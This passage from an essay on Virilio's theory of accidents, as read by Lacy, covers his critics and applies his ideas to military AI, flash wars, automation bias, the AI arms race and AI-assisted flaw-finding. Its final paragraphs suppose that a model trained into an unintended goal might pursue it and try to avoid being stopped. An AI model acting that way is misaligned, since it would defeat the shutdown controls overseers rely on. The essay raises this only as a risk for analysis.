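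Lacy complains that international relations sidelined these warnings as it became more technocratic. Students of the subject still read both authors, so he must mean that the discipline honours them without changing how it works. If he is right, it has gone on training people in the habits that Arendt criticised. But many of Arendt's problem-solvers came from universities, so the University of Disaster could fail in the same way.

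Virilio's own distrust of expert methods had grown by then. In 1986 he had welcomed simulators as the beginning of a science of accidents. Early in *The University of Disaster*, as Cubitt explains, Virilio discusses the software that governments use to model disasters such as nuclear war, climate catastrophe or economic meltdown. He thought that modelling these disasters turned them into things to manage and took away the time in which people might avoid them.

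Aviation supports the earlier view, while Vietnam supports the later one. This may be because a plane crash is impossible to deny, and investigators from outside the airline examine it. The officials who ran the Vietnam War largely judged their own work and could go on believing their models for years.

### Virilio's critics

The architect Claude Parent, who went on to design nuclear power stations, called his former partner Virilio "Mr Catastrophe". Lacy thinks Parent may have been a little defensive. Virilio's academic critics made more specific charges.

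Luke and Ó Tuathail accuse Virilio of exaggeration. His standard answer to this charge, which Kellner quotes, was that he claimed only to "reveal tendencies", not to define the situation. But whether a tendency exists is also a matter of fact, and the tendency in aviation is the opposite of the one he described. Luke later praised Lacy's book, which suggests that he did not think the exaggeration ruined Virilio's work, although praising an interpreter does not withdraw the criticism.

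Kellner calls Virilio's writing of the 1990s "shrilly technophobic and consistently hysterical". Virilio warned of an "information bomb" with its own fallout and described the promoters of the new technology as monks of a fundamentalist religion. Kellner answers that people were widely debating the internet. He sees governments and corporations fighting over technology with citizens who pursue their own projects. Virilio's theory has no such fight, so no group in it can win control of technology.

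Kellner's essay has dated too. In the late 1990s he saw a softer, less violent and "more ecological" capitalism emerging from the personal computer and the internet, though he admitted it was too early to judge. Twenty years later Lacy could point out that Virilio's writing on the information bomb had anticipated worries about fake news and election hacking. Virilio was the better guide on this question, but Kellner is still right that Virilio does not explain who could resist or how.

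In *Fashionable Nonsense* (1998), a book about French intellectuals' misuse of physics and mathematics, the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont complain that Virilio confuses speed with acceleration. His defenders sometimes reply that he does not belong with the postmodernists in the rest of the book, which is fair but does not correct his physics. In a passage from *Polar Inertia* that Featherstone quotes with approval, for example, Virilio reasons that if time can be infinitely small, then "the first minute of the universe is infinite". This does not follow, because a minute still lasts a minute however finely one divides it.

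Such mistakes about physics often do not matter. The argument about missile warning times, for example, depends only on how much time there is to respond. But physics matters in the step from local to global accidents, because Virilio says the danger became global when communication reached its limit, the speed of electromagnetic waves. By his own account, as Kellner summarises it, the telegraph had already made communication instantaneous in the nineteenth century. Signal speed therefore cannot explain why global accidents threaten now. A much better explanation is the number of connected systems and of machines that act on signals without waiting for a person.

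### What negativity can answer

Lacy defends Virilio's negativity as a method. In the book he sets it against the "propaganda of progress", and in the 2018 essay he says Virilio wanted to undermine the "magical thinking" that sometimes entrances politicians, technologists and bureaucrats. Crogan (1999) defends Virilio similarly, valuing him more as a critic of the future than as a forecaster.

This is a good answer to the charge of fatalism, because a man who thought disaster inevitable would have had no reason to propose a museum or a university. Virilio also campaigned for the homeless in Paris, and he told Lotringer that there was work to be done to re-establish politics.

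Cubitt's reading strengthens the answer to the charge of fatalism. Cubitt thinks Virilio was more an "epistemological determinist", who believed that ways of knowing shape society, than the technological determinist Kellner describes. In this reading, power comes from the habit of reducing the world to calculation, and machines follow from that habit. The University of Disaster would be pointless if machines decided everything, but it makes sense if Cubitt is right, because a university can change how experts think.

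Cubitt does not accept all of the theory. He suspects that the modelling of human behaviour grew out of economic crisis management after the 1973 oil shock, and he thinks Virilio attributes far too much power to the media.

Lacy's reply also answers part of Kellner's objection. Kellner partly concedes the point, agreeing that most public talk about new technology was uncritical and that this justified a negative voice. That justification works for officials who believe their own promises, like Arendt's problem-solvers, but much less well for people who are already alarmed and want to know which danger to deal with first, which Perrow could have told them. Negativity also doesn't make up for the missing account of democratic uses, though Lacy partly supplies one by taking the optimism of *The Spiders* seriously.

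The reply does not defend Virilio's exaggeration or his use of physics. His attack on official optimism would have worked better with accurate figures, because an official who finds one false detail has an excuse to ignore the rest.

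## What the book's ideas say about artificial intelligence

Lacy's remarks on AI come from work published after this 2014 book, beginning with his 2018 essay on Virilio's death. He writes there that he had waited two years to read what Virilio thought about artificial intelligence, Trump and cybersecurity, but "there was silence." He consoles himself that "it's all there anyway" in the older writings. This is partly true, because Virilio's ideas about speed and accidents explain a good deal about how armies and companies use AI, but they don't cover one of the main things people fear from it.

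### Lacy on AI since 2018

Lacy mentions AI only briefly. He lists it among the technologies that may produce future accidents and victims. He also treats it as the latest vision machine, which will be used to try to see deeper into people's lives and behaviour. In the bleak future he finds in Virilio, AI and robots lead to "perpetual underemployment" and new techniques of control, rather than the extra leisure and basic income that optimists expect.

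Lacy says most about the arms race. His example is the Third Offset Strategy, an Obama-era plan to keep the United States militarily ahead through new technology. As he describes the reasoning, the United States might not be able to control what machine learning, robotics and biotechnology do to war and society, but it had to stay ahead because rivals might get these technologies first. Virilio had described the same trap in the missile race. A government caught in it can hurry to build AI because it thinks AI is very dangerous.

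The prediction about work has much less to do with Virilio's theory of speed. When Lacy returned to the subject in *The future of control/The control of the future* (2024), he drew the prediction from William Gibson's novels, in which technology makes large parts of society redundant and leaves them to fend for themselves.

Virilio appears only in passing in that article, which looks ahead to 2074. Lacy relies more on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who expected sensors and devices to make surveillance possible everywhere. In Lacy's account, governments can use AI to draw new insights from the data they collect on whole cities and countries. Individuals and small groups may use it to carry out attacks that once required a state, a worry he takes from the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin. He thinks fear of such attacks might drive governments to build "intense societies of control".

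This is endo-colonization again, although Lacy doesn't use the word, and it has a better motive than in *Pure War*. The state no longer needs an idle army in search of enemies, only the belief that anybody with a computer could be dangerous. Lacy also thinks people may get used to surveillance because the devices used to watch them make life easier. Virilio's democracy of emotion explains consent by fear and leaves out this convenience.

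Lacy's longest treatment of AI is in *Theorising Future Conflict* (Lacy, 2023), which describes three tendencies he expects to shape war up to 2049. The "impure" covers hostile acts that stay below the threshold of open war, including cyberattacks. The "granular" concerns the changing scale of conflict, though in the 2024 article he also uses the word for the intimate data that companies collect about people's habits. The "machinic" covers robots and AI.

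Lacy's chapter on AI, "The Great Accelerator? AI and the Future of Warfare", adds a question mark to the title of a late book by Virilio, and the doubt fits Lacy's conclusion. He expects arms races in drones, robotics, AI and quantum computing, but he thinks that problems familiar from the history of war will probably keep shaping how states fight. He rejects both the ruined world of the film *Blade Runner 2049* and the hope that civilisation will end war. His view is far less dramatic than that of Virilio's *Speed and Politics*, in which faster weapons were about to take political decisions out of human hands.

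According to his university page, Lacy also belongs to a group that studies the risks and opportunities of generative AI for armed forces, with funding from Canada's Department of National Defence. The page links to a survey titled "Adaptive Edge". The Government of Canada's *Adaptive Edge* record lists a $50,000 grant to a non-profit, Archipelago of Design, for workshops where defence professionals, academics and AI experts would experiment with generative AI. The record does not name Lacy, but the matching title suggests that it is the same project. The grant ended in January 2025.

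Such workshops are somewhat like Virilio's University of Disaster because they bring a critic together with people who will use the technology. They also risk co-opting the critic, as Lacy thought the war machine co-opted the experts who served it during the Vietnam War.

Lacy's textbook *Future Warfare* (2027), due on 11 January, will introduce students to AI alongside drones, space and quantum warfare. Every chapter includes future scenarios, and at the end readers develop their own wargame. Virilio would probably have approved of this in 1986, when he wanted a museum of simulated breakdowns, but he might not have later, when he distrusted disaster modelling.

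### The war laboratory

Other scholars have applied Virilio's idea of the accident directly to AI. *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), a collection of short essays on military AI, begins with his remark that inventing the ship means inventing the shipwreck, and adds, following him, that innovation needs accidents. The collection does not return to him after the introduction, and none of the essays tests his idea. Marijn Hoijtink's essay on Ukraine as a laboratory for weapons comes closest.

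Hoijtink quotes a Ukrainian minister whose "big mission" was to turn the country into "the world's tech R&D lab". The Americans have also used the war to test technology. Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a pilot programme for detecting objects in images, grew into an experiment on the Ukrainian front. Hoijtink argues that armies now share Silicon Valley's view that a failed experiment is a normal step towards the next version. This makes the experiments very hard to criticise, because the army can present any failure as a lesson learned.

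An army that tests a weapon in battle largely judges the result itself. It has no equivalent of aviation's outside investigators, and the people the weapon hits by mistake have no part in the inquiry.

Hoijtink goes further and warns that war becomes "endless and everywhere" if technology can improve only through use in war. That is too strong. Ukraine is fighting because Russia invaded it, and would have had to fight even if no one had wanted to test drones. The more modest worry is that armies and companies will field systems before anyone knows how they fail.

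### Flash war

Virilio argued, in writing about missile warning times, that people hand decisions to machines when they have too little time to make them. This argument applies to AI more directly than anything else he wrote. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre similarly fears a "flash war", which he named after the Flash Crash of 2010. In such a war, autonomous weapons on two sides would respond to each other and escalate a clash before their commanders understood what was happening.

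In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre described a possible tipping point when combat becomes too fast for humans to respond. He also worried about how anyone would end a war fought at that speed, and admitted that "we don't have good answers". Such a war would be harder to stop than a financial crash. In 2010 the exchange helped stop the crash with a five-second halt, which it could impose because it ran the market. No one has that authority over a battlefield, and each side would suspect that a pause helped the other.

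Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, examine a state's earlier decision about whether to fight at all. They see two ways AI could affect it. A government might let an automated defence system respond to an attack by itself, or leaders might decide using AI predictions and recommendations. For the automated case, they cite the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who imagines a clash between autonomous underwater vehicles. One side fires a warning shot that might have made a human captain turn back, but the other side's vehicle cannot interpret it.

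Scharre takes his comparison from the stock market, and Erskine and Miller do not mention Virilio. They all come very close to Virilio's argument about time without needing his work, which counts in the argument's favor. It also means a reader can understand the danger without the rest of his theory, including the claim that military need drives technology in general.

Virilio expected computer programs to take over the decision to wage nuclear war. Governments have done better than he feared on this point, because the nuclear powers now reject the idea. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

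Erskine and Miller doubt that this is enough. People tend to accept what a computer recommends, a habit known as automation bias, so a president could merely endorse an assessment that nobody in the room can check. The United States also has 18 intelligence organisations, which often cooperate badly. If each runs its own AI, the president could receive contradictory advice during a crisis.

Erskine and Miller also say that language models only imitate reasoning and "always make things up". Their warning does not depend on this claim and may be stronger without it. People defer more to an adviser who is usually right, so better models could make automation bias worse.

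A leader also needs time to disagree. Ingvild Bode, in the collection by Csernatoni and colleagues, points out that anyone who is to be accountable for a decision must have the authority, information and time to make it. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) suggests that this time could disappear without any order to automate, because AI changes what counts as "reasonable delay" as it becomes a normal part of military staff work. An officer who wants another hour to think may look irresponsible if the software has already produced an answer. This is a subtler form of chronopolitics than Virilio's, because the deadline comes from the software rather than an incoming missile.

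### Who says there is a race

In Lacy's account, fear of rivals drives the arms race, and Erskine and Miller ask who spreads that fear. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed to make their models available for American defence and national security work. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. The companies justified such changes by citing competition with China and the defence of democratic values. Erskine and Miller accept that states compete, but argue that the companies are helping to create the race they describe, largely for commercial reasons.

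Their best example is OpenAI's claim to the US government that the AI race was "effectively over" if American companies could not train their models on copyrighted works while Chinese developers could. OpenAI used the language of national security to ask for something that would also save it a great deal of money.

The example counts against Virilio's belief that war comes before profit. It fits well with Lacy's milder version, in which the people who design and sell security are among those who push for more of it. It also suggests a government could slow the race a little by asking for evidence when a company says the country is about to lose.

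### Why war may stay slow

The political scientist Jon Lindsay, another contributor to the collection by Csernatoni and colleagues, doubts that AI will make war as quick and controllable as its enthusiasts expect. In economics, when the price of one good falls, people want more of whatever they use with it. Lindsay applies this to machine learning, which makes prediction easier and so increases demand for the data and judgement that prediction needs. People have to collect and maintain the data, decide what the war is for, and write the rules for what a weapon may attack. Lindsay therefore expects military institutions to become more important as armies use more AI.

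The enemy also interferes. Lindsay quotes the deputy commander of a Ukrainian drone battalion as saying that his side was losing the electronic warfare fight because Russian jamming was disrupting the Starlink satellite service that the drones relied on. Even an army with excellent technology can get stuck, and Lindsay notes that the American war in Afghanistan lasted longer than the Trojan War.

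This argument is strong on how long wars last but weaker on how they begin. Within minutes, two automated systems could start a war that their governments then fight for ten years. Bad data also slows an army only when its commander is careful, since a careless one acts on it at once. Jamming may encourage automation, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator is useless unless it can operate without instructions.

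Institutions can slow things down only if the people who run them want to. Hoijtink describes armies setting up new offices outside their normal bureaucracy to avoid red tape and adopt commercial technology faster. Some of that red tape is wasteful, but it also includes checking that Lindsay relies on.

### Searching software for flaws

The main idea of Lacy's 2014 book, that the pursuit of safety produces new insecurity, should also apply to using AI to find flaws in software. Neither Lacy nor Virilio has applied it this way.

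AI lets defenders search much more code for flaws, so that they can repair them before attackers find them. If Lacy's idea holds here, the search should create dangers of its own.

A rise in reported flaws would not be enough to show this, because a simple count does not separate old flaws from new ones. A flaw may be reported years after a programmer made the mistake, and an AI that finds such a flaw has only revealed a danger that was already there. Other flaws may be new, because AI also writes software and makes mistakes of its own.

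Revealing a flaw can still be dangerous. A flaw does no harm while nobody knows about it. Once a researcher reports it, the software's maintainers have to write a fix and users have to install it. If the flaw becomes public before they finish, attackers can use the report too. Whether anyone is harmed then depends on who is faster, the kind of contest Virilio thought would replace the struggle over territory.

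AI could put defenders at a disadvantage if it speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them. Maintainers would then face a growing backlog of reports, and attackers could exploit any unrepaired flaw they learned about.

Even a rise in attacks would not prove Lacy right, because attackers can also use AI and might find the same flaws on their own. Before blaming the search for security, we would need to know how many of the exploited flaws attackers learned about from defenders' reports.

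The danger may also be temporary. A good fix removes a flaw permanently, so a bad year for exploited software could lead to several better ones. The safest conclusion is that looking for flaws can make people less safe for as long as flaws are found faster than they are fixed. This is narrower than Lacy's claim but more useful, because it points to a remedy. Companies that use AI to find flaws could also pay for the fixes.

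### Accidents and aims

None of these cases depends on a machine having aims of its own. A ship has none, and the program that helped cause the Flash Crash was carrying out its instructions. Lacy mentions another good example, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a television drama about British sub-postmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted because faulty accounting software showed that money was missing. People went to prison because an institution trusted software that had no aims, and Lacy expects AI management systems to make such situations more intense.

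Researchers who work on AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, also worry that training might leave a model with a goal nobody chose, and that the model might then pursue it skilfully. This failure could occur in a single model working exactly as training shaped it, even if no part breaks and the failure doesn't spread to other systems.

Lacy leaves this concern to "more apocalyptic commentators" and moves on to cyberwar. Erskine and Miller set it aside in their first paragraph, and Lindsay thinks the horrors of military AI will come more from the people who use it than from misaligned machines. Elke Schwarz, in the collection by Csernatoni and colleagues, argues that talk of an AI apocalypse gives power to the technology executives who claim to understand it. She may well be right about who benefits, but her argument doesn't show whether a particular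 model is misaligned.

Virilio's theory of accidents can explain why the problem of AI models with bad goals might get worse. A company that fears its rivals has a reason to release a model before checking its goals properly, and connected systems would let a model with bad goals interfere with more. The theory can't be used to determine whether a particular model's goals are bad, because that depends on the model and its training.

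The remedies differ as well. The five-second halt worked in 2010 partly because none of the trading programs was trying to prevent it. A model with its own goals might have a reason to avoid being stopped, so engineers could not assume that a safeguard designed for accidents would work.
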